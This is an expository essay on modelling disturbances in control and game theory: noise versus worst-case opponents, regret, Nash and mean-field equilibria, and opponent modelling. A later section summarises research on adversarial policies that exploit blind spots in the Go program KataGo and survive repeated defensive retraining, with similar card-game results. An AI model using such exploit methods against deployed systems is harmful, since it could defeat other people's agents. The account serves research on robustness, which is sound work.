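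A constant distribution is a strong assumption, since markets and weather change. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Linear-Quadratic Control under Distributional Drift*, let the mean and covariance change from step to step within two budgets. One limits the sum of the squared changes, so the distribution can move slowly for a long time or quickly for a short time. The other limits how far the distribution strays from the nominal one and for how long. The comparator knows the whole sequence of distributions in advance, but not the individual disturbances.

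The agent must now decide how quickly to discount old data. Suppose the mean in the running example starts at zero and wanders at random, with its variance growing by 0.01 per unit of time. The best tracker averages over roughly the last 10 units of time. Its regret over 100 units is about 10, while an agent that ignores the drift has a regret of about 50. The tracker does worse than an agent learning a mean that stays constant, because old observations become less useful as the mean drifts. In the published trading experiments, the controller designed for drift had substantially lower worst-case regret over the drifting set than the one designed for a constant law.

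### Who chooses the radius?

All of these methods replace the choice between noise and opponent with the choice of a number. In the running example, moving θs from 0 to 1 produces every gain from 1 upwards, so an engineer who can justify any θ can justify any of those controllers. The objection is that the design then reflects the engineer's taste, and the robustness guarantee makes it look better justified than it is.

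The most common reply is that the radius reflects how much data the engineer has. Al Taha and Bitar read their two radii as degrees of confidence in the estimated mean and covariance. They suggest choosing them by cross-validation, which means designing the controller on part of the record and checking which radii work best on the rest. In their experiments, controllers built this way from small samples could outperform other data-driven designs on new data. Yan and Scherer note that more data allow a smaller Wasserstein set, or greater confidence that the set contains the true distribution. These methods work when the future resembles the record. If a plant has only operated in calm weather, an engineer using cross-validation will choose a small radius, even if storms are coming.

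Hansen and Sargent propose a test that does not need a controller. They ask how easily the decision maker could have distinguished the worst distribution in the set from the nominal one with the available data. If the two could almost certainly have been told apart, the set is too large. At θs = 3/4 the worst distribution in the running example accumulates 1.125 units of relative entropy per unit of time, so it would almost always be detectable with 10 units of data. An engineer with 10 units of data who allows one unit of relative entropy in total, which leaves roughly a one in four chance of confusing the two distributions, gets a θs of about 0.42 and a gain of about 1.3. Performance is then 4 percent worse on average if the noise really is white. With 100 units of data the gain falls to about 1.1. Someone still has to choose the permitted chance of confusion, but people can discuss that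 choice without knowing control theory. Like cross-validation, the test covers only departures that were present in the data.

Minimizing regret offers some protection against a radius that is too large. Among rules of the form u = −kx, the gain that minimizes the worst cost goes to infinity as the set grows, while the gain that minimizes the worst regret against the clairvoyant rises only to 1.73, with an average cost 15 percent above the best. The helicopter figures show that this protection can fail on other plants. Regret against a controller that knows only the distribution takes the agent's learning into account, but if the distribution may drift, the designer must also choose budgets for the drift. The agent cannot estimate these budgets from a short record, because slow drift at first looks like a constant distribution.

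## Other agents as players with their own goals

The models so far describe a disturbance by its size, its frequencies or its probability distribution, but many disturbances are the actions of other people, firms or programs with their own goals. For example, two heating systems may serve the same room, or two countries may fish the same stock. Game theorists predict what the other agent will do from what it wants, because it doesn't act at random and rarely wants the first agent to lose as much as possible.

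John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, thought that the stochastic model could not fit other agents with their own goals. In a passage quoted in *Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014), they argue that other people's choices cannot be "described by statistical assumptions" because those people are also reasoning about what to do.

### Zero-sum and general-sum games

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, while in a general-sum game the total payoff can vary, so the players may gain or lose together. A player's security strategy, or maximin strategy, has the best worst-case payoff over everything the others might do. A best response is the strategy that gives the highest payoff against a particular choice by the others. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the rest.

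Ismail uses a small game that goes back to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler. Alfa picks a row and Beta a column, and each cell gives Alfa's payoff, then Beta's.

| | Beta plays a | Beta plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Alfa plays a | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| Alfa plays b | 1, 13 | 5, 1 |

If Alfa tosses a fair coin, he gets 3 on average whatever Beta does, and no other strategy guarantees him more. If Beta's payoffs were the negatives of Alfa's, Beta could hold Alfa to 3 by tossing a coin too. Neither could then gain by changing strategy, so the two security strategies would form an equilibrium. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that security strategies form an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, provided that players may randomize. The saddle point of the H-infinity game is a similar equilibrium in continuous time.

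The essay *Why you should minimax in two-player zero-sum games* argues for minimax play on the assumption that the opponent will predict the player's strategy correctly and then do what is best for himself. In a zero-sum game, this also does her the most harm. The argument fails in general-sum games and in games with more than two players, where the others need not be trying to reduce her payoff.

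With the payoffs actually shown in the table, the only equilibrium has Alfa playing a three-quarters of the time and Beta playing it half the time, which gives Alfa 3 and Beta 4. Beta can also guarantee herself 4 by playing a a quarter of the time. Each player can therefore secure their equilibrium payoff alone, whereas their equilibrium strategy secures it only if the other player cooperates. If Beta always played b, for example, Alfa's equilibrium strategy would earn him only 2. According to Ismail, John Harsanyi argued in 1966 that players in such games should choose their security strategies, and Aumann and Maschler leaned toward the same view.

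Ismail then gives both players a third action, called trick. A player who uses it gets 0, and the other player loses a small amount, say 0.01, unless they also play trick. The security strategy is now trick, because it guarantees 0 while a and b can each lead to a loss of 0.01. Two cautious players would both choose it and get 0 instead of 3 and 4. They would be guarding against a move that Beta could make only by giving up an expected payoff of 4. The old equilibrium is still an equilibrium, because neither player would gain by switching to trick.

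### A partner with the same target

Suppose a second agent chooses the push w in the running example, so that dx/dt = u + w. The state starts at 1 and there is no noise. The first agent's cost is again the integral of x² + u², and the second agent's cost is the integral of x² + w². Both want the state near zero, but each would rather the other did the pushing.

In a feedback Nash equilibrium, each agent chooses its action by a rule based on the current state, and neither can lower its own cost by changing its rule while the other's stays the same. *Feedback Nash equilibria in uncertain infinite time horizon differential games* (Engwerda, van den Broek and Schumacher, 2000) defines this equilibrium for linear rules that together bring the state back to the target.

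Suppose the partner plays w = −px. The agent then faces the plant dx/dt = −px + u, and the method used for LQG control, without the noise term, gives

1 − k² − 2pk = 0, so k = √(1 + p²) − p.

The partner solves the same equation with k and p exchanged. Setting k = p gives 3k² = 1, so each agent has a gain of 0.577. When an agent best-responds from a starting state of 1, its cost equals its gain, so each agent's cost is 0.58. Başar and Zhu (2011) prove in *Prices of Anarchy, Information, and Cooperation in Differential Games* that a plant without drift has only one equilibrium of this kind.

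If the agent ignores its partner and uses k = 1, the best gain for an agent on its own, the partner's best response is a gain of 0.41. The agent's cost is then 0.71 and the partner's is 0.41. If the agent treats the partner as an enemy and uses k = 2, the partner's gain falls to 0.24 and the agent's cost rises to 1.12, nearly twice its equilibrium cost. All of the extra cost comes from effort the partner would otherwise have shared.

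More generally, an agent that fixes its gain at k and lets its partner respond has a loss of √(1 + k²)/2. This is lowest at k = 0, where the agent does nothing and has a loss of 0.5, while its partner has a loss of 1. So an agent that can convince its partner that it will never help does better than in equilibrium.

The equilibrium is not the best outcome for the pair either. Their total cost is lowest when both use a gain of 1, which gives each a cost of 0.5. Başar and Zhu measure such losses by the price of anarchy, the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable total, which here is about 1.15. Each agent would also choose a gain of 1 if it were alone, so two agents that ignore each other reach the best joint outcome, though only because the plant has no drift. This outcome is hard to sustain because either agent can lower its own cost to 0.41 by cutting its gain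 to 0.41, which raises the other's cost to 0.71.

### Rivals and enemies

The two agents' goals may overlap only in part. Suppose the first agent wants the state at 0 and the second wants it at 1, so the second agent's cost per unit of time is (x − 1)² + w². In equilibrium, the state settles at 0.5, and the agents keep pushing against each other with a force of 0.87 each. Each incurs a cost of 1 per unit of time, 0.25 for being off target and 0.75 for effort that the other cancels. If they agreed to stop pushing once the state reached 0.5, each would incur a cost of only 0.25.

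Here the agent benefits from being firm. If it commits to u = −kx and the rival best-responds, the state settles at 1/(1 + k²), and the agent's cost per unit of time is also 1/(1 + k²). The higher the gain, the more the rival gives up. With a partner that shared the agent's target, a higher gain only meant doing more of the work. But firmness is dangerous if the rival is firm too. When both use a gain of 5 around their own targets, each pushes with a force of 2.5 and has a cost of 6.5 per unit of time.

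A purely hostile player might choose the disturbance w = 1.5x from the H-infinity game, which makes the state grow without bound if the agent's gain is below 1.5.

| Agent's gain | Total cost, partner with the same target | Cost per unit of time, rival that wants x = 1 | Total cost, enemy playing w = 1.5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.577 | 0.58 | 0.75 | no limit |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.12 | 0.20 | 5.00 |
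| 3.30 | 1.73 | 0.08 | 3.30 |

In this table, the partner and the rival best-respond to the agent's gain, while the enemy follows a fixed rule. The best gain against that rule is 3.30. The H-infinity controller has a gain of only 2 because the game's score rewards the agent for every unit of energy its opponent uses, whereas a real agent doesn't benefit from its enemy's energy use.

A real enemy also has reason to limit its own effort. Suppose the enemy maximizes the integral of x² minus 0.13 times the energy it uses, while the agent minimizes only its usual cost. In equilibrium the enemy plays w = 1.5x and the agent plays u = −3.30x. Their goals for x are opposed, but the game is not zero-sum because the penalty on each side's effort is not a gain for the other.

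### The case for a guarantee

All of these calculations require the agent to know what the other agent wants. Often it doesn't, and even a well-known partner's goals can change, as when a firm gets new owners. Defenders of the worst-case model reply that only a security strategy gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the other agent's intentions. From a starting state of 1, the agent with k = 2 has a cost of at most 2 plus 4/3 of the energy of w, regardless of who chooses w or why. The equilibrium gain of 0.577 is much more fragile, with a worst-case cost per unit of disturbance energy of 4, compared with 1.25 for k = 2.

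*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) lists other advantages of playing maximin. A maximin player needs to know only its own payoffs. It doesn't need to coordinate with anyone, because each of its maximin strategies guarantees the same minimum payoff whatever the others choose. Computers can find maximin strategies quickly for finite two-player games, whereas nobody knows a fast general method for finding Nash equilibria.

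They also dispute the common view that this caution must lower a player's payoff outside zero-sum games. A security strategy may earn far more than it guarantees, since the other player may not be trying to hurt the player who uses it. They give examples of symmetric games in which two maximin players both earn more than two Nash players do, and in which a maximin player does at least as well as a Nash player when the two meet. In these games, maximin players earn more on average if both types meet their own kind equally often. The advantage of mutual maximin play over equilibrium also survives small changes in the payoffs, which is possible only if both players have at least two actions and one of them has at least three.

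The running example partly supports them. Two cautious agents with a gain of 1.15, the H-infinity design for γ² = 4, each have a cost of about 0.51 when they share a target. Two equilibrium players each have a cost of 0.58, because each leaves more of the work to the other. When a cautious agent meets an equilibrium player with a gain of 0.577, however, the cautious agent's cost is 0.67 and the other's is 0.38, because the equilibrium player does less of the work and still benefits from the cautious agent's effort. The cautious rule therefore has the lower average cost only if agents meet their own kind more than 80 percent of the time.

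The guarantee also limits the agent's cost only in proportion to the energy the other agent spends. Against an agent with k = 2, the enemy with a penalty of 0.13 per unit of energy would push harder than w = 1.5x. By pushing with almost 2x, it could keep the state from returning for as long as it liked, at a penalty of about 0.52 for every unit of x² it gained. Since nothing limits the size of the push in this example, no value of k gives the agent a finite worst-case cost.

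A compromise is to plan for the worst only where the agent has no better information. Engwerda and colleagues analyse players who best-respond to each other while each prepares for a worst-case disturbance from outside the game. If an outside push d also acts on the shared plant, so that dx/dt = u + w + d, the equation for the agent's gain becomes

1 − k² − 2pk + k²/γ² = 0.

With γ² = 4/3, both agents choose a gain of 0.67, slightly above the 0.577 they would choose without the outside push and far below 2. The agents follow the same equations if they are risk-averse and the outside push is white noise, as in risk-sensitive control. Their protection depends on both taking part. If one stops acting, the other, with a gain of 0.67, has a worst-case cost of 3.25 per unit of outside energy.

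Each player in such a game prepares for the disturbance that would hurt it most. Jank and Kremer point out in *Disturbed Discrete Time Linear-Quadratic Open-Loop Nash games* that the players will generally expect different paths for the state. For instance, two agents with targets on opposite sides may each prepare for a push towards the other's target, although the push cannot go both ways at once. Both plans are then more cautious than any single disturbance would justify.

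Ismail compromises by narrowing the set of moves that a player guards against. Each player judges a proposed agreement by the worst payoff it could get if the other player either keeps the agreement or breaks it in a way that benefits itself. In the game with the trick action, Alfa no longer has to guard against trick, since Beta would lose by using it, and the players can again count on 3 and 4.

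In the running example, suppose the agents agree on a gain of 1 each. The partner does better by cutting its gain to anything between 0 and 1, so the agent's cost could rise from 0.5 to almost 1. If they agree on 0.577 each instead, neither has a reason to cheat, and the agent can count on a cost of 0.58. To check whether its partner has a reason to cheat, the agent must know the partner's payoffs but need not trust its promises. The check offers no protection if the agent is wrong about what its partner wants.

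### Several equilibria

An agent that knows every player's goals may still not know what to do, because the game can have several equilibria. *The Solution Set of the n-Player Scalar Feedback Nash Algebraic Riccati Equations* (Engwerda, 1999) counts the equilibria for systems with one state variable. A two-player game can have one or three, and an N-player game can have up to 2ᴺ − 1, which is 1,023 for ten players.

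The running example has multiple equilibria once the plant drifts away from the target quickly enough. With dx/dt = 2x + u + w and a shared target, the three equilibrium pairs of gains are (1.55, 1.55), (3.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 3.73). Each agent's cost from a starting state of 1 equals its gain, so each prefers the equilibrium in which its own gain is 0.27 and the other agent does nearly all the control. If both use 0.27, their combined gain of 0.54 is too weak to overcome the drift. The error then doubles about every half unit of time, and both agents have unlimited costs even though each followed an equilibrium strategy. If both instead assume that they have to do the control themselves and use 3.73, each has a cost of 1.37, which is less than the 1.55 of the symmetric equilibrium.

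An agent can avoid the disaster by playing as if it were alone, with a gain of 4.24. This gain stabilises the state even if the partner does nothing, but if the partner best-responds, the agent's loss is 3.87, slightly more than in its least favourable equilibrium.

A fixed end date usually removes the ambiguity. According to *Asymptotic analysis of linear feedback Nash equilibria in nonzero-sum linear–quadratic differential games*, the feedback equilibrium is almost always unique for any finite duration, but its behavior as the game gets longer depends strongly on the penalties for the final state. In the drifting example, if one agent has a slightly larger final penalty than the other, its gain stays near 3.73 for most of a long game, while the other's stays near 0.27. An agent would need to know its partner's preferences very precisely to predict which of them will do most of the work.

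Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Feedback Nash Equilibria*, find that when players give less weight to future costs, an equilibrium can also fail to stabilize the plant even though every player's cost is finite. Suppose both agents in the drifting example discount future costs at a rate of 2.2 per unit of time. Either agent alone would choose a gain of about 2.25, which exceeds the drift of 2 and brings the state back. Together they have only one equilibrium, with a gain of 0.95 each, and their combined gain of 1.90 is less than the drift. The error then doubles about every seven units of time, although both agents want it to be zero.

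### Crowds

Defenders of the stochastic model can reply that much of this difficulty disappears in large crowds. A driver doesn't need to know every other driver's goals to predict the evening traffic. Mean-field games, which two groups of mathematicians and engineers introduced independently in the mid-2000s, formalize this idea. Each agent responds to the distribution of the whole population and treats its own effect on that distribution as negligible. The distribution must be the one that results when everyone responds to it this way.

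Suppose that each of many agents has its own state x, which it wants to keep near zero, and that the average state m of the population pushes on everyone:

dx/dt = u + 1.5m + noise.

The noise is independent across agents, so it almost cancels in the average, m. An agent that has only seen the population in calm conditions might conclude that m is zero apart from small fluctuations, and use the LQG rule u = −x. If every agent does this, the average follows dm/dt = −m + 1.5m = 0.5m, and any small fluctuation grows without limit. The agent's observations were accurate, but they didn't show how the population would behave once m moved away from zero.

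In the mean-field solution, agents expect the average to decay as exp(−t/2) and also counter the push they expect from it, which gives u = −x − m. The average then follows dm/dt = −2m + 1.5m = −0.5m, as the agents expected. Each agent needs to know only its own state and the average, without predicting any other individual. This is a strong argument for modelling a crowd as a distribution, provided the distribution comes from the agents' incentives as well as from past data.

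The approximation depends on each agent having very little influence on whatever the others respond to, so it can fail even in a large population. Suppose 100 agents share the single state of the original running example, and each agent's cost counts its own effort but not the others'. In the feedback equilibrium, each has a gain of 1/√199, or about 0.071, and a cost of 0.071. The lowest achievable cost is 0.01 each, so the price of anarchy is about 7, and it grows with the number of agents. Başar and Zhu give an approximation for large populations that depends on the other players only through a total, so an agent in this example doesn't need to know them individually either.

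The agent does need to know whether the others react to the state. If all 100 commit at the start to a schedule of pushes and never look at the state again, each has an equilibrium cost of about 0.051, which is 29 percent less than when they can see the state. When the agents can see the state, each knows that the others will make up for some of its own shirking, so everyone shirks more. Başar and Zhu show that for large populations this effect can change the cost by a factor of up to √2, and in this example the factor approaches √2 as the population grows. An agent that treated the others' combined push as a fixed forecast would therefore make a lasting error, because each agent's push changes the state they all react to.

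The approximation fails in a similar way when a few players are large. If one company controls 40 of 100 agents, the others have to model that company as a player.

### Predicting a single agent

When there is only one other agent, the agent can try to learn its behaviour, which researchers call opponent modelling. In the running example without noise, the agent can infer the push from the motion of the state and divide it by x to get the other agent's gain. It can then choose its best response without knowing the other agent's goals. Against w = 1.5x, it would choose k = 3.30 and have a loss of 3.30, compared with 5 for the H-infinity controller, which has k = 2. Against a helpful partner with a gain of 1, it would choose k = 0.41 and have a loss of 0.41, compared with 0.83 for the H-infinity controller.

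Noise slows learning. If white noise of unit intensity also acts on the plant and both agents use the equilibrium gain of 0.577, the agent needs about 58 units of time to estimate its partner's gain with a standard error of 0.2. When the two agents control the state better, it moves less, so the agent can learn less from it.

A learned model also describes only how the other agent has behaved so far. Suppose the generous partner turns hostile when the state is at 1 and plays w = 1.5x, and the agent takes one unit of time to notice. The agent's gain is still 0.41 during that time, so the state almost triples before it reacts, and its total cost is about 33. The H-infinity controller, with k = 2, would have a total cost of 5. It has the lower expected cost if the chance of such a switch is more than about 1.5 percent.

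The result depends heavily on how quickly the agent detects the switch. If it notices within 0.1 units of time, its loss after the switch is about 4.2, which is less than the H-infinity controller's, and its loss is also lower for as long as the partner stays friendly. Opponent modelling is therefore most attractive when the agent can observe the other's actions directly and change its own quickly.

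Even if an agent predicts its partner perfectly and immediately, a partner that knows the agent will best-respond can exploit this by no longer working. The agent then raises its gain to 1 and has a cost of 1, while the partner's cost is 0.5, less than its equilibrium cost of 0.58. If the agent instead kept its gain fixed at 0.577, the partner's cost for doing nothing would be 0.87, so it would do better to help. Keeping the gain fixed would be a mistake only if the partner really couldn't help, in which case the agent's cost would be 1.15 instead of 1.

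## Whether the environment responds to the agent

Advocates of worst-case and stochastic models disagree first about whether an agent should expect disturbances to depend on its state, actions or policy. For example, a partner might stop working because it expects the agent to cover for it, whereas wind does not respond to the agent.

An oblivious disturbance does not depend on the agent's actions. Some adaptive disturbances react during the run, as when a rival shop cuts its price an hour after the agent does. Others come from someone who studied the agent's policy beforehand to find a weakness, and who may be able to prepare every disturbance in advance without watching the run.

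### What each kind of disturbance breaks

If a disturbance is oblivious, meaning that it doesn't respond to the agent, that is mostly a reason against designing for the worst case. In the running example, dx/dt = u + w, the cautious agent with u = −2x has an average cost 25 percent above the minimum under white noise. But a steady headwind is also oblivious, so a designer who knows that a disturbance is oblivious still has to find the right distribution for it.

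A reacting disturbance breaks the noise calculation itself. Suppose that a push w acts on the plant in addition to white noise of intensity σ². Under u = −kx, the average of x² changes at the rate

−2k × (average of x²) + 2 × (average of xw) + σ².

LQG control leaves out the middle term because the noise doesn't depend on x. If an opponent plays w = 1.5x, the average of x² settles at σ²/(2(k − 1.5)). With k = 2 and unit noise, the opponent raises this average from 0.25 to 1 and the average cost from 1.25 to 5.

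Regret's failure is harder to notice. Regret usually compares the agent with a better-informed controller facing the same recorded disturbances. Suppose the state starts at 1, there is no noise, and the agent with k = 2 faces w = 1.5x. The agent records a disturbance of 1.5 exp(−t/2) and has a total cost of 5. A clairvoyant controller given this record as a fixed schedule would take exactly the same actions, so the agent's regret is zero. But an agent with k = 3.30 would have had a cost of 3.30, because bringing the state back sooner would have reduced the disturbance.

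Goel and Hassibi (2020), in *Regret-optimal measurement-feedback control*, describe a milder version of this problem. When a controller sees only noisy measurements, its earlier actions affect what it measures later, so two controllers facing the same disturbance receive different information. Goel and Hassibi prove that no clairvoyant controller limited to such measurements has the lowest cost in every case, so the designer must choose a comparator. The disturbance in their setting is the same for every controller, but an environment that reacts can produce different disturbances for different controllers.

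An opponent who has studied the policy can exploit flaws that ordinary operation almost never reveals. Suppose a learned controller plays u = −2x within 3 units of the target but, because of a training fault, does nothing beyond that. Under unit white noise, the state would take about 7 million units of time on average to get that far, so the controller would look excellent in noise tests. An opponent who knows about the fault can push the state there with about 36 units of energy, after which even a tiny steady push carries it away.

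In principle, the worst-case bound covers an opponent that responds to the agent. Engineers can compute the bound for a linear plant with a known controller, but they usually cannot for a large neural network, so they have to train an attacker to search for the worst case.

### Reactions without hostility

An environment can respond to an agent without having a goal. Unmodelled drift, for example, affects the average of xw just as an opponent's push does. In *Feedback Adaptation to Unpredictable Force Fields in 250 ms*, volunteers reached forward against a sideways force of 13 newtons for each metre per second of forward speed. The force appeared on one trial in six and pushed left or right at random. A slower reach met a weaker force, so the force responded to the volunteer's movement, but it had no goal.

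A helpful reaction also breaks the noise assumption. If a partner adds w = −0.5x to unit white noise, the agent with k = 1 has an average cost of 0.67 instead of the 1.0 it computed. Lowering its gain to 0.62 would reduce the cost further, to 0.62. An agent that treated the partner as an enemy would raise its gain instead, at the costs worked out in the previous section. The agent therefore needs to know whether the partner reacts and, if so, in which direction.

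### A regression test

In the running example, the agent can look for a reaction in its own data. It recovers the push by subtracting the effect of its own action u, as before, and regresses the push on the value of x at the start of each short interval. The slope is near 0 for white noise, 1.5 for the opponent and −0.5 for the helpful partner. Without the subtraction, the agent with k = 2 would find a slope of −2 in pure noise, caused by its own feedback.

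When k = 2 and unit noise is the only disturbance, the standard error of the slope is about 2/√T after T units of time. After 16 units it is 0.5, so a true slope of 1.5 would be three standard errors from zero. After 100 units it is 0.2. An agent with k = 5 needs 2.5 times as much data for the same precision, because its state varies less.

However, a slope of 1.5 doesn't identify the cause. The table shows five environments, each with unit white noise in addition to whatever the first column describes. It gives the slope the agent would find with unlimited data and the agent's average cost per unit of time, first with a gain of 2 and then with a gain of 3.

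| Environment | Slope at k = 2 | Cost at k = 2 | Slope at k = 3 | Cost at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Opponent reacts to the state, w = 1.5x | 1.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.33 |
| Opponent reacts to the action, w = −0.75u | 1.5 | 5 | 2.25 | 6.67 |
| Opponent reads the policy and sets w = (k − 0.5)x | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Slow oblivious push of typical size 1.73 | 1.5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

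In the last row, the push only appears to respond to the agent. A slow push of size w holds the state near w/k, so the two move together. A careful analyst could detect this from the record, because the state would hover around a slowly wandering centre. At k = 2 the three opponents push identically, so no amount of data collected at that gain can tell them apart. Raising the gain to 3 helps against one of them and hurts against the other two.

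The agent can learn more by adding small random nudges to its action. The action is then no longer a fixed multiple of the state, so the regression can separate reactions to the action from reactions to the state. The nudges also help distinguish a reacting opponent from a slow gust, which doesn't respond to them. Each unit-sized nudge adds about 1.25 to the total cost of the k = 2 agent if nothing reacts and about 5 if the disturbance is w = 1.5x. Nudges cannot reveal the opponent who reads the policy, because that opponent changes its behaviour only when the policy changes.

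An opponent can also wait before acting. Suppose it does nothing while the state is within 2 of the target and plays w = 3x beyond that. The agent with k = 2 will on average collect about 500 units of data without interference before the noise first carries the state that far. Its estimated slope would then be zero with a standard error of about 0.09, and the opponent could drive the state away at the next opportunity. Statistics on past behaviour do not protect the agent here unless it has reason to think the opponent had something to gain by acting earlier.

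The test also assumes that the agent records whatever the opponent reacts to. If a competitor responds to the agent's bank balance, its actions may show no relation to the agent's prices. Measurement errors in x hide reactions too. If the errors have the same variance as x, the estimated slope is half its true value, even when a separate sensor measures the push accurately.

### Go programs and the opponents trained to beat them

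Go programs offer the clearest evidence about opponents who study a policy. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself, so its opponent in training always reacted to its moves. An idealized version of this training converges to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit in a two-player zero-sum game.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker couldn't read the weights of KataGo's neural network, but it could submit any position to the network and see the output, which it used during its own search to predict KataGo's replies. Training the first attacker took 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search (without examining possible continuations), this attacker won 99.9 percent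 of games by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game.

The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained another attacker, which lured KataGo into letting it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the network without search and 95.7 percent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any human at that setting. With 10 million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72 percent of the time.

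Both attackers lose to human amateurs. They beat KataGo by steering the game into positions that it handled badly and had seldom met in training, as the opponent in the earlier example did with the fault beyond 3. The attackers needed access to a frozen copy of KataGo only while they were learning. Human experts later carried out the same attack by hand, and it also worked against other Go programs that the attacker had never trained against.

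KataGo's developer tried to repair the flaw by adding positions from the attack to its training, beginning in December 2022, and the retrained program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then continued training that attacker against the repaired program. This training used 8 percent of the computation spent on the defence and raised the attacker's win rate from 0 to 92 percent. A separate attacker found an unrelated trick that leads KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and it won 91 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

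Researchers tried to defend KataGo with nine rounds of training. In each round, the victim learned to beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then learned to beat the improved victim. The final victim beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, but the last attacker still won 42 percent of games against it, even when the victim searched 65,536 positions per move. A new attacker that had not taken part in the intermediate rounds used less than 5 percent of the victim's computation and won 81 percent of games when the victim searched 512 positions per move. Replacing KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer did not remove its weakness to ring-shaped groups of stones either.

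The most recent KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked, from May 2024, lost 56 percent of games when searching 65,536 positions per move, although its training included examples of earlier attacks. The defences seem to make attacks harder, since the original attacker won 97 percent of games against an unprotected network with far less search. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play contributes to the weakness, because a program that only meets its own style of play is unlikely to explore unusual positions.

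A player who has no copy of KataGo and has never heard of the attack will lose to the program. The threat therefore depends on whether someone can practise against the system or learn from somebody who has. Anyone can practise against a program whose weights are public.

Results in card games suggest that the problem is more general, and they show that ordinary matches reveal little about it. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares agents for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Agents that were closely matched when they played each other were 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to exploit it. Each of these opponents was trained only once, so luck in training may account for part of the gap.

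*When Actions Disappear* (2026) compared random and targeted removal of some of the actions available to an agent that had learned poker by self-play. An adversary that had learned by playing repeatedly against the trained agent did the targeted removal. It did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in a version of the game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. More training did not help the attacked agents recover, and the attack also worked on other agents. Testing only random removal would have underestimated the possible damage, especially in the larger game.

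### Training with an adversary that applies forces

Designers can train a controller against an attacker that looks for its weaknesses. In 2017 Lerrel Pinto and colleagues trained simulated robots together with a second learner that applied forces to their bodies and was rewarded when the robots did badly. When tested without an opponent, the resulting controllers coped better with changes in the robot's mass or the friction of the ground. This method is a learned version of the H-infinity game, suited to systems whose equations nobody can solve.

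Training the agent and adversary in alternation can also overshoot. Suppose the agent in the running example starts with k = 2 and the adversary maximizes the agent's cost minus 4/3 per unit of its own energy. The adversary's best reply is w = 1.5x. The agent, minimizing only its own cost, responds with k = 3.30. The adversary then moves to w = 1.90x, and the agent to k = 4.04. The gain rises without limit, and by the next round the agent's average cost under white noise is 2.43, up from 1.25 at k = 2.

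The H-infinity game credits the agent for the energy the adversary uses. A designer who neither does this nor limits the forces has to decide when to stop.

### How people respond to unpredictable pushes

People face the same choice between models when they move where something might jostle them. In two experiments reported in *Robust Control in Human Reaching Movements* (Crevecoeur, Scott and Cluff, 2019), volunteers reached for a target and sometimes met an unexpected force. After a single unpredictable disturbance, they moved faster on the following reaches and corrected more strongly when something pushed the arm, which reduced the effect of later pushes in any direction. They also tensed opposing muscles at the same time (co-contraction), which makes the muscles respond more strongly to being stretched or shortened.

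The researchers had simulated the task with an LQG controller and a worst-case H-infinity controller. According to the ModelDB description of *Reaching movements with robust or stochastic optimal control models*, the worst-case controller had higher gains, moved faster towards the target and responded more vigorously to pushes, as the volunteers did. The apparatus did not target weaknesses in anyone's movements. The volunteers seem to have used a worst-case strategy because they had no good model of the force, which is also the main argument for H-infinity control when there is no opponent.

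*The nervous system tunes sensorimotor gains when reaching in variable mechanical environments* (Maurus, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) used disturbances much closer to white noise. Sixteen people made 15-centimetre reaches while a motorized frame twisted the elbow. The frame applied a new torque every 25 milliseconds, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 newton-metre. The participants again moved faster, and identical test pushes displaced their hands less than before. In a second experiment with 28 people, doubling the standard deviation raised peak speed further, including on trials with no random torques.

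This dependence on the strength of the noise is evidence about which model people use. In LQG control, the noise intensity changes the Kalman filter's gain but not the feedback gain. This could explain stronger corrections, but the faster movement on undisturbed trials is harder to explain. Risk-sensitive control fits the faster movement better because its feedback gain rises with the noise intensity. A pure worst-case strategy that ignored the statistics would have produced the same behavior at both noise levels. Maurus and colleagues conclude that people move along a continuum between the models.

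A steering experiment points more towards a fixed cautious strategy. In *Human Steering Control Under Unpredictable Disturbances*, Liu, Cooke and colleagues (2026) seated 24 people on a sled that moved from side to side under a mixture of nine oscillations with random timing. They steered to keep a cartoon car on a road that was 12, 15 or 20 centimetres wide. An efficient driver would compensate less on the wide road, where small errors do no harm. The size of the volunteers' compensation for the pushes at each frequency did not differ detectably with road width, although its timing shifted somewhat. They kept the car on the road 76 percent of the time on the narrow road and 94 percent on the wide one.

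Liu and colleagues read this as a preference for robustness, but they also acknowledge that the volunteers may have been unable to adjust their strategy enough. The data would look the same if volunteers were already steering as hard as they could on the narrow road and then kept the habit. The pushes also did not depend on what the volunteers did, so the study can't show how people act against something that reacts to them. *When anticipation is not enough* finds that a mixture of robust control and rapid adaptation improves people's performance when they reach in changing environments.

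### AI agents alone and in competition

Researchers can test a language-model system that runs a simulated business either in a fixed simulation or among competitors that react to it. Adding such competitors does not always change the system's score by much. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025) directly compares the two settings for an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent is a market maker, which earns money by offering to buy and sell the same asset at slightly different prices. Its Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) was 1.749 when it traded alone in a fixed simulated market and 1.639, about 6 percent lower, when an aggressive rival joined the same market.

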